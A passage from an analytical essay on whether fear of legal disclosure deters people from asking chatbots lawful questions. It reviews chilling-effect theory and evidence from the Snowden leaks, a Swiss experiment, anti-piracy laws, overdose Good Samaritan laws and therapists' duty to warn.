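His silence can also cost other people something. Suppose that the chatbot has been giving waiters an outdated rule, and that his complaint about the answer would lead the provider to correct it. If the correction is worth $30 to later users, then at a perceived chance of 1 in 400, asking would bring $70 in benefits against $55 in costs. But the waiter receives only $40 of the benefits, so he sensibly keeps quiet. Writing e for the benefit to others, this happens whenever

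b < pL + c < b + e

The later users never learn what they missed, so they have no reason to complain. American constitutional law makes some allowance for third parties in speech cases through the overbreadth doctrine. As *Measuring the Chilling Effect* (Canes-Wrone and Dorf, 2015) describes, the doctrine lets someone whose own speech is unprotected challenge a law because it also restricts the protected speech of others.

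The gap between private and social cost can be even wider, because part of L may be somebody else's gain. If the tenant in the earlier example loses her deposit because of what she typed, her landlord keeps the money. She counts the whole deposit as a loss, but society loses only the time and legal fees.

Better information would help if the waiter's fear is exaggerated. If his real risk is 1 in 100,000, his expected loss is 20 cents, and he would ask if somebody convinced him of this. Better information would not help a person whose real risk is 1 in 400. She would stay quiet until somebody reduced the risk or the loss, and later users would keep missing out on the $30.

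### One account in ten million

Published figures might reassure the waiter. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* says that the company disclosed the content of 84 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 9.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. At that rate, his first guess of 1 in 1,000 is nearly ten thousand times too high, and his expected loss is a fifth of a cent. The loss itself would have to exceed $330 million before it made sense for him not to ask.

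This average is a poor guide to any particular person's risk, because police don't pick accounts at random. Suppose that 10,000 ChatGPT users were under criminal investigation during those six months (the true number is unknown) and that all 84 accounts belonged to them. Their chance of disclosure would then be 1 in 119, and everyone else's would be zero. With $20,000 at stake, a 1 in 119 chance means an expected loss of $168, several times what the waiter's answer was worth to him. Heppner knew he was the target of a fraud investigation when he used Claude, so an average over all users would have been useless to him.

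The figure counts only disclosures to governments, so it does not measure the risk to people in litigation. Their risk depends on how relevant a chatbot's records are to the case and whether the other side thinks to demand them.

The figure also covers only one provider and leaves out device searches, national security demands, OpenAI's own referrals, and cases where the government obtained only a name or payment details.

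The risk also grows over time, because a conversation can stay in someone's history for years. If the rate stayed the same for ten years and different accounts were affected each time, the chance would rise to about 1 in 480,000. The rate is unlikely to stay the same, since requests for content nearly doubled in the following six months.

For a lawful user with no connection to an investigation, however, even one in 9.5 million may overstate the risk. Some of the 84 accounts presumably belonged to people who had committed the crimes in question, and disclosure can clear someone of suspicion. But users are unlikely to hear about cases where it does, because a conversation that a detective reads and puts aside doesn't make the news.

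### Doing what others seem to do

Penney, a legal scholar, doubts that people weigh costs and benefits as deterrence theory assumes. He cites many experiments in which they did not, and other research showing that they often don't know the law. One review of studies found that criminal punishment has a "modest to negligible" deterrent effect. If the threat of prison does so little to deter offenders, it is hard to see why a remote chance of legal trouble would strongly deter people from asking lawful questions.

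People also seem to hold back when they face no punishment. In *Lamont*, the 1965 case about communist literature, anyone who wanted the material had to tell the post office. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chilling Effect* points out that recipients faced no penalty, yet the Supreme Court thought the rule would deter people who were afraid to let the government know what they wanted to read. A chatbot user is in much the same position, since she can't get an answer without putting her interest on record. Penney's own study of Wikipedia found that readers turned away from articles on terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013.

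Penney argues that people who are unsure what to do follow what they take to be the social norm. He relies on a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, and people tested alone gave widely varying answers. In groups of three, they converged on a shared answer, and they kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone. In experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel, participants facing an ambiguous legal rule relied mainly on social norms to decide how to behave, and they did so more as the ambiguity increased. Obeying the law is itself a strong norm, so on Penney's account people in doubt avoid anything that might look improper, even if they believe it is lawful.

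He therefore expects little chilling from ordinary statutes, more from surveillance, and most from threats aimed at a particular person. A personal threat draws attention to the norm and can be swift and certain enough to deter. For chatbots, this would mean that a clause in the terms of service has little effect, while a message telling a user that staff have flagged her conversation has a large one.

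Penney also argues that chilling changes what people say as well as how much they say. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, writes that people who fear government punishment often express themselves less, or differently. The waiter might ask only how the tax authorities treat tips. That is an innocuous question, but the answer would not help him with the two years he is worried about.

Penney goes too far against Schauer when he argues that fear of legal harm cannot explain the Wikipedia results because reading the articles was legal and the press had reported no arrests for it. Schauer was writing about people who fear that the legal system will make a mistake. Penney accepts earlier in the article that someone might avoid a monitored activity because monitoring raises the risk of a false accusation. A person about to open an article on dirty bombs could easily have had that fear.

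The conformity theory is also very flexible. Penney uses it to explain why some people fall silent online and why others become abusive where abuse is the norm. To test it on chatbot users, researchers would need to know what those users think others do. Under this theory, someone who believes that everybody confides in ChatGPT might confide more.

### The feeling of being watched

According to Festic, Büchi and colleagues in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, the psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo were probably the first to study the inhibiting effect of surveillance under the name "chilling effects", in 1975. White and Zimbardo started from the idea that people like to stand out among supporters but prefer to be anonymous when they feel threatened. Surveillance singles people out, so they censor themselves to be less conspicuous. In a chatbot conversation, details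 such as the father's heart tablets or the dog that scratched the floor make a user conspicuous, so this explanation fits a loss of candour particularly well. White and Zimbardo also drew on reactance, people's resistance to losing a freedom. It can make people defiant, so some users might respond to a warning by asking more.

Festic and colleagues distinguish chilling effects from the "spiral of silence", in which people keep unpopular opinions to themselves because they fear isolation. That fear requires an audience, which a private chat lacks. But users can still feel watched there, even if nobody is reading. In the framework they use, a news report or an experience online makes monitoring more noticeable, and people then hold back for a while. The same person might ask freely one week and cautiously the next, and a single survey comparing anxious users with relaxed ones could miss that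 change.

Penney sees further support in experiments where a picture of eyes made people behave more honestly or generously. This evidence is weaker. Two pooled analyses found that such pictures did not increase generosity, although Penney cites later work that found an effect when participants also had a cue about what others had given. Even if the effect is real, giving more money to a stranger is quite different from leaving a symptom out of a medical question.

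### Doubts about the evidence

In 2013, the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick examined how American courts use the chilling effect to justify free speech rules. In libel law, for example, officials who sue over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The usual justification is that a rule stricter on speakers would scare people out of saying true things. Kendrick accepts that some laws probably chill speech, but argues that the effect is too hard to measure for courts to base their choice of rule on it. Penney quotes her as calling the evidence "flimsy".

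Her objection also applies to the waiter. With a different guess at p or L, the same formula would have him ask in every case or in none. The example shows how legal risk could stop someone from asking a lawful question, but a legislature deciding whether to make users liable for outputs would need to know how often that happens.

David Sklansky, a criminal law scholar and former federal prosecutor, raised a similar doubt about surveillance in 2014. Penney reports that Sklansky found little evidence that it chills people, although many scholars believe it does. This doubt is part of a broader complaint he makes in Stanford Law School's *David Sklansky*, that courts and scholars have concentrated too much on the control of personal information, when privacy is about much more. The Supreme Court was also unconvinced in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). It held that people who feared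 government surveillance could not sue on that basis, calling their fears "too speculative" and the resulting harms "self-inflicted".

Penney replies that researchers have since produced enough studies to shift the debate from whether chilling effects exist to how they work. This answers Sklansky reasonably well, because much of that research appeared after his article and concerns surveillance. It answers Kendrick less well, because she was writing about legal rules, and Penney himself expects ordinary statutes to chill people only slightly. If he is right, users will worry more about who might read the conversation than about who is liable for an answer.

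## How much do people hold back when they think they are watched?

On 6 June 2013, newspapers began to report on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme the NSA used to obtain data from nine technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. According to the agency's slides, it had been collecting data from Google since 2009, but most people first heard about it that June. Researchers could therefore treat the leaks as a natural experiment, a comparison made possible by an event they did not arrange. If people avoid sensitive subjects when they feel watched, traffic to those subjects should have fallen in June 2013, while traffic to harmless subjects should have carried on as before.

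### Wikipedia before and after the leaks

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million views. He chose articles that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". To check that these topics worried people, he asked 415 people recruited online to rate them. He asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, and the average answer was 2.62 out of 5, which is not very likely.

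Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards, or by 19%. But that could happen to any website that was slowly losing readers. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. The equation is

views = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × A + β₃ × s + error

where t is the number of months since the start of the data, A is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and s is the number of months since the event. The starting level is β₀ and the monthly growth before the event is β₁. A sudden drop shows up in β₂, and a change in the rate of growth shows up in β₃.

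Total views across all 48 articles immediately fell by 995,085, about a third of May's total. The growth rate did not change significantly, so views slowly rose again after the drop.

The article on Hamas had a large influence on this result. Fighting in Gaza sent readers to it in November 2012 and again in July 2014, when it had 1.2 million views, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. When Penney excluded it from the analysis, the sudden drop shrank to 24%, but the remaining articles went from gaining about 41,000 views a month before the leaks to losing about 26,000 a month afterwards. He took this as a sign of a long-term and possibly permanent chilling effect.

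It was reasonable to remove the Hamas page, because its spikes had nothing to do with the NSA. But a claim that the effect is permanent is fragile if it depends on one article out of 48. The claim also depends on what would have happened without the leaks. The trend from before the leaks, extended to August 2014, reaches about 3.6 million views, while the trend after them ends at roughly 2 million. The whole gap is an effect of surveillance only if interest in terrorism would otherwise have kept growing at the same rate for over a year.

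Penney also compared the terrorism articles with groups of articles that he expected to worry nobody.

| Articles | Immediate fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism (without Hamas) | 24% | Yes |
| 30 of the most privacy-sensitive of these | 26% | Yes |
| 23 on security agencies and related topics | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% | No |
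| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

The 15% fall in views across Wikipedia is a problem for Penney's argument, since most of the encyclopedia has nothing to do with terrorism. Summer may explain some of the fall, because his equation doesn't adjust for the season. Penney subtracts the general fall from the 24% fall for the terrorism articles, which leaves about 10%. This is probably a better estimate of the chilling effect than 24%.

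The 19% fall for the security articles is also a problem for Penney's argument. One result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them could be due to chance, and Penney reports no test of that difference. His case is stronger after he corrects for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the previous month's. The corrected fall is 25% for the most sensitive terrorism articles and only 7% for the security articles.

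*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised Penney's thoroughness but pointed out that his counts of article views covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, so the terrorism articles could have seemed to lose readers relative to the whole site when those readers had only changed devices. A gradual move to phones would not cause a sudden drop in one month, but it could explain part of the decline that followed.

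### Google searches in 11 countries, then 41

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, looked for the same effect in Google searches. They collected weekly search volumes for 282 terms during 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list and others from Google's 50 most popular searches of the year. For the rest, they asked a group of young professionals to name searches that would be embarrassing if other people found out.

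Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one search term was to get the searcher into trouble with the government or with a friend. The ratings were needed because the official list included harmless words such as "agriculture". Marthews and Tucker could then check whether searches fell more for terms that people thought were risky.

Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. Searches for terms that could cause trouble with a friend fell less, and mainly outside the United States. American users seem to have worried about the government without becoming much more worried about embarrassment.

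The 10% figure is an average over the seven months after the leaks, so a lasting fall would look the same as a deeper one that faded. Google publishes search volumes only as an index from 0 to 100, so nobody can work out how many fewer searches people made. Users switching to more private search engines can explain only a little of the fall, because DuckDuckGo, the best-known alternative, still had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

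Estimates of the effect vary. Penney puts Marthews and Tucker's result at 5%, perhaps because he used a different version of their paper. When the first version came out in 2014, one report claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, called this "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite decrease. Marthews and Tucker later extended the study to 41 countries and 523,340 observations. According to Festic and colleagues, this 2017 version again found significant falls in searches for terms that were personally sensitive or that the government considered sensitive.

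These totals can't show how the drop was spread among users. A 10% drop could mean that everyone made a tenth fewer sensitive searches, or that a tenth of users stopped making them and the rest did not change.

### Did the worry last?

The main evidence against a lasting effect comes from Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, which followed American web users from May 2013 to January 2014. Preibusch used data on Bing searches, visits to web pages about privacy, and the use of tools that hide a person's identity online.

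People's interest in privacy rose only slightly and soon faded. The share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after the leaks, while the share searching for the "royal baby" rose by 1.5 points on the day Prince George was born. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23%, but by the second week they were back to their earlier level or below it. Use of Tor, a network that conceals what its users are browsing, grew by up to 10%, but only between the third and fifth weeks. News coverage of surveillance continued throughout the study, so an end to coverage does not explain why interest faded.

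Preibusch measured whether people sought protection, whereas Penney measured whether they avoided a subject. Someone can decide against opening an article on dirty bombs without installing software or reading about privacy, so both could be right about the first few weeks. Their findings are harder to reconcile over a longer period, because if most people had stopped thinking about surveillance by August 2013, it is unclear why fear of it would still have kept readers away from terrorism articles a year later.

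Two studies on different websites found a drop of around 5 to 10% in the most sensitive searches and page views, so the evidence for the drop is fairly good. The evidence that it lasted is much weaker.

### A randomised experiment in Switzerland

No study of June 2013 can fully isolate the effect of the leaks, because many other things happened that month. Festic and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing when people read about surveillance. They recruited internet users from German-speaking Switzerland who were representative of that population in age, gender and education. Over six weeks in September and October 2023, they sent each participant 19 prompts, one every three days. They analyzed responses from the 827 people who answered at least 12.

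Each prompt began with a notification about the use of data, followed by a short news article on a sensitive subject such as online dating or health apps. At every prompt, a participant had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned data tracking. On abortion, for example, the version without tracking reported a new ban in some US states. The version with tracking was about women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that the data could be used in connection with the ban. Participants thought the study was about how they read news online.

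After each article, the researchers measured three things.

- **Sharing opinions.** Participants rated how comfortable they would feel giving their opinion on the subject online, from 1 to 5.
- **Searching.** Participants said whether they felt comfortable looking up sensitive information on the subject. Those who did then searched for it and pasted in a link to what they found.
- **Disclosing information.** For some subjects, participants faced a personal question, such as whether they were vaccinated against COVID. They could answer yes or no, or say that they did not feel comfortable answering online.

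The surveillance versions lowered comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points. That is about half the gap between women and men, as women's comfort was 0.36 points lower throughout the study. The researchers estimate that individual effects ranged from a fall of about 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17. If these effects follow a bell curve, as such models usually assume, about one person in six became more comfortable.

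For searching, the odds ratio is 0.87, meaning the odds that a person was willing to search were 13% lower. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the number of people willing to search fell by less than 13%. If a participant has a 70% chance of being comfortable searching after an ordinary article, her odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 0.87 gives 2.03, which corresponds to a chance of 67%. In 100 such situations, about three searches would be lost, with a margin of error from about one to five.

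The odds ratio for disclosing information was 0.77. With the same assumed starting point of 70%, the chance of answering would fall to about 64%. This effect seems larger than the one on searching, but the margins of error overlap.

These effects are small, but the surveillance versions also made people feel only slightly more watched. Participants rated statements such as "My every move is watched online" at 3.77 out of 5 on average after the surveillance versions and 3.69 after the ordinary ones. They already felt watched, so a single article could add little. Festic and colleagues argue that the experiment underestimates how much people hold back in everyday life because it measures only the effect of one more reminder. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show how large the full effect is, because all the participants already lived with surveillance.

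The articles also differed in more than the mention of surveillance. A reader of the period-tracking story learns that data might have legal consequences and that other women are already taking precautions. Either could make her more careful, even if she doesn't feel watched. The researchers excluded two of the 19 topics from the results because the surveillance versions had not made people feel more watched. Excluding them was sensible, but it may make the average effect look slightly larger.

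### Why the effect appeared within people

The results above compare each participant's own responses across prompts. Participants were less comfortable when a prompt had them read about surveillance than when it didn't. Festic and colleagues also tested whether participants who had read more of the surveillance versions were less comfortable overall than those who had read fewer. They found a significant difference only for searching.

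They conclude that chilling effects are mainly momentary reactions, although repeated reminders may have a cumulative effect on searching. But the study's design made the comparison between people much weaker. Everyone had the same 70% chance of seeing the surveillance version at each prompt, so most people saw it about 13 times out of 19, give or take two. The effect of a two-article difference is unlikely to be detectable when some people are already far more open than others.

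The second comparison is too imprecise to settle much. For sharing opinions, it suggests that a person who always read the surveillance version would be 0.42 points less comfortable than one who never did, a larger drop than 0.17. But the margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.9 to a rise of about 0.1, so the result is compatible with either no lasting effect or a considerable one.

The within-person result suggests that people don't carry the whole reaction from one prompt to the next. If reading about surveillance had made them cautious about everything for weeks, they would have been just as cautious when they read an ordinary article three days later, and the researchers would have found little difference. Either the caution partly wears off within days, or it is limited to the subject of the article. The experiment can't show which, because each participant saw each subject only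 once.

### Saying and doing

People may say they are uncomfortable with something and then do it anyway. Research on the "privacy paradox", which Penney reviews, has repeatedly found that people who say they care about privacy often don't protect it online.

The Swiss measure of opinion sharing is open to this objection because nobody had to post an opinion. The measure of searching is closer to behaviour, since participants who said yes had to find something and paste the link. The measure of disclosure is closer still, because people who declined to say whether they were vaccinated did withhold the information, although from a university. The researchers later interviewed 33 participants in groups, and those who noticed a difference from their everyday behaviour said they had held back less in the study because they trusted the university.

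Surveys that ask people whether they hold back produce much larger numbers. In an earlier Swiss survey of 1,202 internet users, which Festic and colleagues summarise, between 20% and 45% reported a chilling effect, depending on the activity. In a survey by the American writers' organisation PEN, which Marthews and Tucker cite, 28% of members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the NSA leaks. These results are compatible with a 10% fall in searches, because a person who avoided one search all year can truthfully say that she held back, even though she hardly changed the total.

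### Where researchers found little or no effect

Several studies found weaker effects than a theory of chilling would predict, or none. Festic and colleagues summarise three of them in their review.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) pressured social networks to remove illegal content such as hate speech. Critics of such laws fear that users will also avoid posting lawful comments. Maaß, Wortelker and Rott (2024) compared more than seven million comments posted before and after the law took effect on ten public Facebook pages of German parties and media outlets. The share of deleted comments rose slightly in the first two months, but people did not comment less and the tone of their comments did not change.

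This is good evidence against a large effect on public political comments, but weaker evidence about private questions. People who argue on a party's Facebook page have already chosen to speak in public, and the law's penalties fell on the companies rather than on them. Total numbers could also hide some people withdrawing while others took their place.

Mak, Koo and Rojas (2024) surveyed 504 Hong Kong residents in two rounds and found no direct chilling effect of the 2020 national security law on political expression on Facebook, although the law threatened individuals with severe punishment. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but their fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully, and they then became more politically active.

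Some of them may have been defying the law, while others may have found a safer way to speak. Both are possible among chatbot users, who can remove names from a question and still ask it. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of political behaviour that the law could punish. The most frightened residents may have refused to take part or answered cautiously, so the finding does not rule out a chilling effect among them.

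Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) tested whether teaching people about privacy makes them hold back. Some of the 500 participants, mostly female Austrian students, learned how companies collect data, and others learned how to protect themselves. Neither lesson significantly changed what participants did. Those who learned how companies collect data even reported weaker chilling effects over time.

This seems to conflict with the Swiss experiment, where reading about data collection made people less comfortable. The results may differ because people learned about it in different ways. A lesson explains how tracking works in general, while a news story about women deleting their apps gives readers a reason to worry about a particular subject. This is only a guess, because nobody has compared the two kinds of material in one experiment, and young students may react differently from the general population.

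The type of notice people see also seems to matter. In an experiment by Stoycheff (2023) with 540 Americans, a notice about tracking cookies and one about content moderation both provoked negative feelings, but only the tracking notice made people hold back. If chatbots work the same way, users will hold back more because their questions might be recorded than because the system might refuse to answer.

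### From searches to private conversations

A chatbot user, like someone searching Google or reading Wikipedia, is alone and wants information, and a company may keep a record of what she asked. If there were a major scandal over chatbot records, a reasonable first guess is that questions about the subjects that seemed most dangerous would fall by 5 to 10%, as sensitive searches did. That figure would probably be too high for chatbot use as a whole, since views of articles about bridges hardly changed.

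The results on sharing opinions and commenting on Facebook are less relevant because they concern speaking in front of other people. But a private conversation can reveal far more than a search. Someone who looks up a heart drug reveals an interest in it, while the daughter in the earlier example also reveals what her father took that morning. She has more to lose from disclosure than a Wikipedia reader and more to gain from a good answer.

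She can also ask her question but leave out the double dose, and a count of conversations would not detect the omission. Among these studies, the Swiss question about vaccination comes closest to measuring candour, but participants could hold back only by openly refusing to answer. Leaving a detail out of a question is easier, so people may do it more often.

People may hold back more when a warning is directed at them personally. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker accept that a driver who sees a police car reacts more strongly than someone who reads about mass surveillance, because the police car suggests that the authorities are interested in that driver. This fits Penney's view that threats aimed at a particular person chill the most. All the studies of 2013 measured reactions to mass surveillance, so they may understate the effect of a personal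 warning from a chatbot's provider.

News reports about chatbot records in court are closer to the Swiss articles. If a story makes people cautious only about its subject, a report about a woman whose questions on abortion reached the police would mainly discourage other women from asking about abortion, and people would still ask about tax as before. A provider that looked only at total use might not notice the drop in abortion questions.

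## What happened when earlier laws penalised users or people seeking help?

File sharing is a better test of how people react to a threat of punishment than the Snowden leaks, which made people aware of surveillance but did not threaten anyone with a new penalty. The record industry first sued the services that let people swap music, and a legal battle shut down Napster, the best known, in 2001. Similar services soon replaced it, so the industry began suing their users.

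### American lawsuits against downloaders

On 8 September 2003, American record companies sued 261 people for sharing songs. Over five years they sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, according to EFF's *RIAA v. The People*. The law allowed damages of up to $150,000 per violation, and some defendants quickly settled for a reported $2,500 to $10,000. About 35 million Americans were downloading music in the spring of 2003, so the companies pursued roughly one in 1,200. That is close to the waiter's first guess in the earlier example, and far above the rate at which OpenAI disclosed users' conversations to governments.

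In telephone surveys, the share of internet users who said they downloaded music peaked at 32% in October 2002. It fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, according to Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers*. It then rose to 18% in February 2004 and 22% in January 2005, according to Pew Internet & American Life Project's *One in five downloaders has copied files from other people's iPods* (2005).

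Some people may have kept downloading but stopped admitting it. The research company comScore, which monitored people's computers directly, also found fewer users of the main file-sharing programs. The declines ranged from 9% to 59% over the year to November 2003, but most of that year came before the lawsuits.

*Is P2P dying or just hiding?*, by Karagiannis, Broido and colleagues, compared two one-hour recordings of internet traffic on a major link between San Jose and Seattle and found no collapse in file sharing. By their preferred estimate, file sharing rose from 8% to 14% of southbound traffic between May 2003 and January 2004, and fell from 10.7% to 9.9% of northbound traffic. They write in their summary that the proportion never fell in their data, but the northbound figures contradict this. They also showed that newer programs disguised their traffic, so a count of the old programs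 missed people who had switched. The sample is small, and the volume of traffic can hold steady while the number of people sharing files falls, if those who remain share more.

The lawsuits probably deterred the people most at risk. In *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006) tracked 2,056 users of the file-sharing program Kazaa and found that heavy sharers cut back more than light ones. The industry had said it was pursuing people who shared 1,000 songs or more, so heavy sharers could greatly reduce their risk by sharing less. This fits Calfee and Craswell's model, in which people respond to how far they can reduce the risk. Plenty of music was still available.

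None of this evidence measures how much lawful use people gave up. The closest is Pew Research Center's *14% of Internet users say they no longer download music files*, in which 60% of internet users who had never downloaded music said the lawsuits would keep them from doing so in future. Pew's questions did not separate authorised from unauthorised downloads, so some of these people may have meant lawful downloads too. But many of them might not have started downloading even without the lawsuits, and visits to paid music services were growing at the time.

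### Sweden's six-month effect

A Swedish law that took effect on 1 April 2009 let copyright holders ask a court to make internet providers identify the person behind an internet address. The working paper *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) reports that Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% overnight.

To estimate how much of the fall in traffic was due to the law, Adermon and Liang used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a place with the law to the change over the same period in similar places without it. For example, if traffic had risen by 5% in Norway and Finland while falling by 10% in Sweden, the estimated effect would be a fall of 15 percentage points. The published version, *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), estimates that the law reduced traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over the first six months, after which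 both effects almost completely disappeared.

Weak enforcement is the most likely reason. In the law's first months, no court case led a provider to hand over a name, because every case was appealed. Several providers also announced that they would destroy the records copyright holders needed. People who had stopped sharing in April could see by autumn that nobody had been convicted. The trial of the founders of The Pirate Bay, a Swedish file-sharing site, was also in the news that spring and may have added to the initial fear.

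Social norms did not change either. *Intellectual property law compliance in Europe* (Svensson and Larsson, 2012) surveyed young Swedes before and after the law to measure how strongly they felt that they should not share files. Neither the sharers nor the people around them thought file sharing was wrong, according to The Local's *Support for file sharing remains high in Sweden* (2012). Penney's theory that people look to social norms when the law is uncertain would predict a weak effect here. It would also predict that a legal threat deters people for longer where the activity already feels improper, as asking a chatbot about drugs or sex might.

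Adermon and Liang attribute the whole fall in traffic to reduced piracy, because the law concerned nothing else. That is a reasonable assumption for a study of music sales, but it rules out a chilling effect. If some people also stopped using file-sharing software for lawful downloads, such as free software, their caution would appear in the results as reduced piracy.

### France's disputed warnings

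A 2009 French law created an agency, Hadopi, to warn people whose internet connections were used for illegal file sharing. Two warnings came before any legal action. A third violation within a year could bring the person before a criminal court, which could suspend their internet account for up to a month.

*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales rose 22 to 25% more than sales in the other countries. The rise began in March 2009, when many people in France started searching for "Hadopi", the country's anti-piracy law, although the law took effect only in October and the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010. Sales were still higher two years later. They rose by 30% for rap and hip hop, the most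 pirated genres, and by 7% for genres such as classical and jazz, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out equal effects.

The record companies supplied the sales data, and their trade body paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version. A more serious limitation is that the law applied only in France, so anything else that changed there that spring could have contributed to the results.

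In *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) disagree that fear explains the sales. They used a May 2012 survey of 2,000 French internet users, 22% of whom used the file-sharing networks that Hadopi monitored. On average, respondents put the chance of detection at 36%. In a simple comparison, people whose estimate was ten percentage points higher were one point less likely to use the networks. But experience of piracy can make people think detection is unlikely. When the researchers corrected for this, they found that the perceived chance of detection had no significant effect on whether people shared files or how often.

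They suggest that publicity about lawful music services raised iTunes sales instead. This fits poorly with the timing, because the agency did not begin its educational work until mid-2010, more than a year after sales rose. Their survey also compares more and less worried people who all lived under the law, so it could miss an effect that made everyone slightly more cautious.

Most respondents to the survey overestimated the law's reach. Hadopi monitored only file-sharing networks, yet 68% thought it monitored direct downloads from websites, 37% streaming, and 12% the swapping of files offline. People who wrongly believed that it monitored direct downloads were less likely to use them illegally. A mistaken belief in monitoring can therefore accompany a real change in behaviour, although the behaviour avoided in this case was unlawful. A chatbot user who overestimates what her provider reports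 could avoid lawful questions for the same reason.

| Country and measure | Initial change | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| US: internet users who said they downloaded music | From 29% to 14% | 22% by January 2005 |
| Sweden: internet traffic | 16% lower over six months | Almost no effect after six months |
| France: iTunes sales | 22–25% higher | Still higher after two years |

Music fans who gave up file sharing could buy the same song for about a euro. People who are afraid to ask a chatbot about a debt or a drug may have no alternative that cheap, so they lose more by not asking but also have a stronger reason to ask despite the risk.

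### Calling an ambulance for an overdose

People who see a friend overdose on illegal drugs need help quickly, but an emergency call can bring the police. Most American states have passed Good Samaritan laws that give the caller limited immunity, usually for minor offences such as drug possession. Unlike the file-sharing laws, which added a legal risk, these laws remove one. If fear was keeping people from calling, calls should rise and deaths should fall.

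The most detailed national evidence comes from *Good Samaritan laws and overdose mortality in the United States* (Hamilton, Davis and colleagues, 2021), which compared overdose deaths in more than 3,000 counties from 2013 to 2018, before and after states changed their laws. Where the law protected people from arrest when they called for help, and the state had also made naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, easier to get, overdose deaths were 7% lower two years later. Where the law protected callers only at a later stage, such as prosecution, deaths did not fall significantly.

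The distinction between arrest and prosecution makes sense from the caller's point of view, because someone who is arrested and later released can still spend a night in a cell. But Hamilton and colleagues counted deaths rather than calls, so they can't show that people phoned more often. Of three earlier national studies they cite, two found no significant effect and one found 15% fewer deaths. The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed 17 studies in *Drug Misuse* (2021) and found a general pattern of lower death rates in states with these laws, but warned that the evidence was limited.

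Studies of whether people call for help are less encouraging. Moallef, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *A drug-related Good Samaritan Law and calling emergency medical services*, interviewed 540 drug users in Vancouver who had recently witnessed an overdose. The share who had called for help was 52.7% (138 of 262) before Canada's 2017 Good Samaritan law and 52.5% (146 of 278) afterwards. The interviewers had not asked about overdoses between May 2016 and May 2018, so the study could have missed a brief rise just after the law.

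*Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration* analyses 5,521 reports from people in Pittsburgh who had used naloxone on someone. Calls for help rose for a time after Pennsylvania's law of December 2014, then declined, and in the last six months of the study people called for help in only 5.4% of cases. Staff thought calls had risen partly because naloxone was being given to more people who did not use drugs and had less to fear. Others may have stopped calling because the naloxone worked.

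Stated intentions are a poor guide to whether people call for help at an overdose. *Intention to seek emergency medical services during community overdose events* reports that, after learning about the law, 89.6% of people surveyed in British Columbia said they would call. In Vancouver, only half actually did, although the two groups differed.

The effect on calls is weak partly because many people don't know the law, as GAO found. Immunity also often comes with conditions. In Ohio, according to *It's a last straw situation*, a person can use it only twice, may have to prove that she obtained a referral for addiction treatment within 30 days, and cannot use it while on probation or parole. Moallef and colleagues add that drug users fear losing their housing or custody of their children, and immunity from a possession charge doesn't protect them from either.

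People also call without saying what happened. In workshops reported in *Considerations for the design of overdose education and naloxone distribution interventions*, a relative or friend of someone who had taken opioids advised callers not to mention an overdose, in the hope that the ambulance crew would come without the police: "Just say, 'my friend is not breathing.'" A count of emergency calls would include such a call as a success, even though the dispatcher would not know about the overdose and so might not know that naloxone was needed.

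### Therapists and doctors who must report

A chatbot provider that reports dangerous users to the police is in a position therapists have been in since the 1970s. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a therapist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient threatens, which can mean warning that person. Many states followed, some requiring a warning and others only permitting one.

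In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared changes in homicide rates among states that adopted duty-to-warn rules for therapists at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. His explanation is that patients who expect their therapist to report them hide their violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that therapists may avoid dangerous patients.

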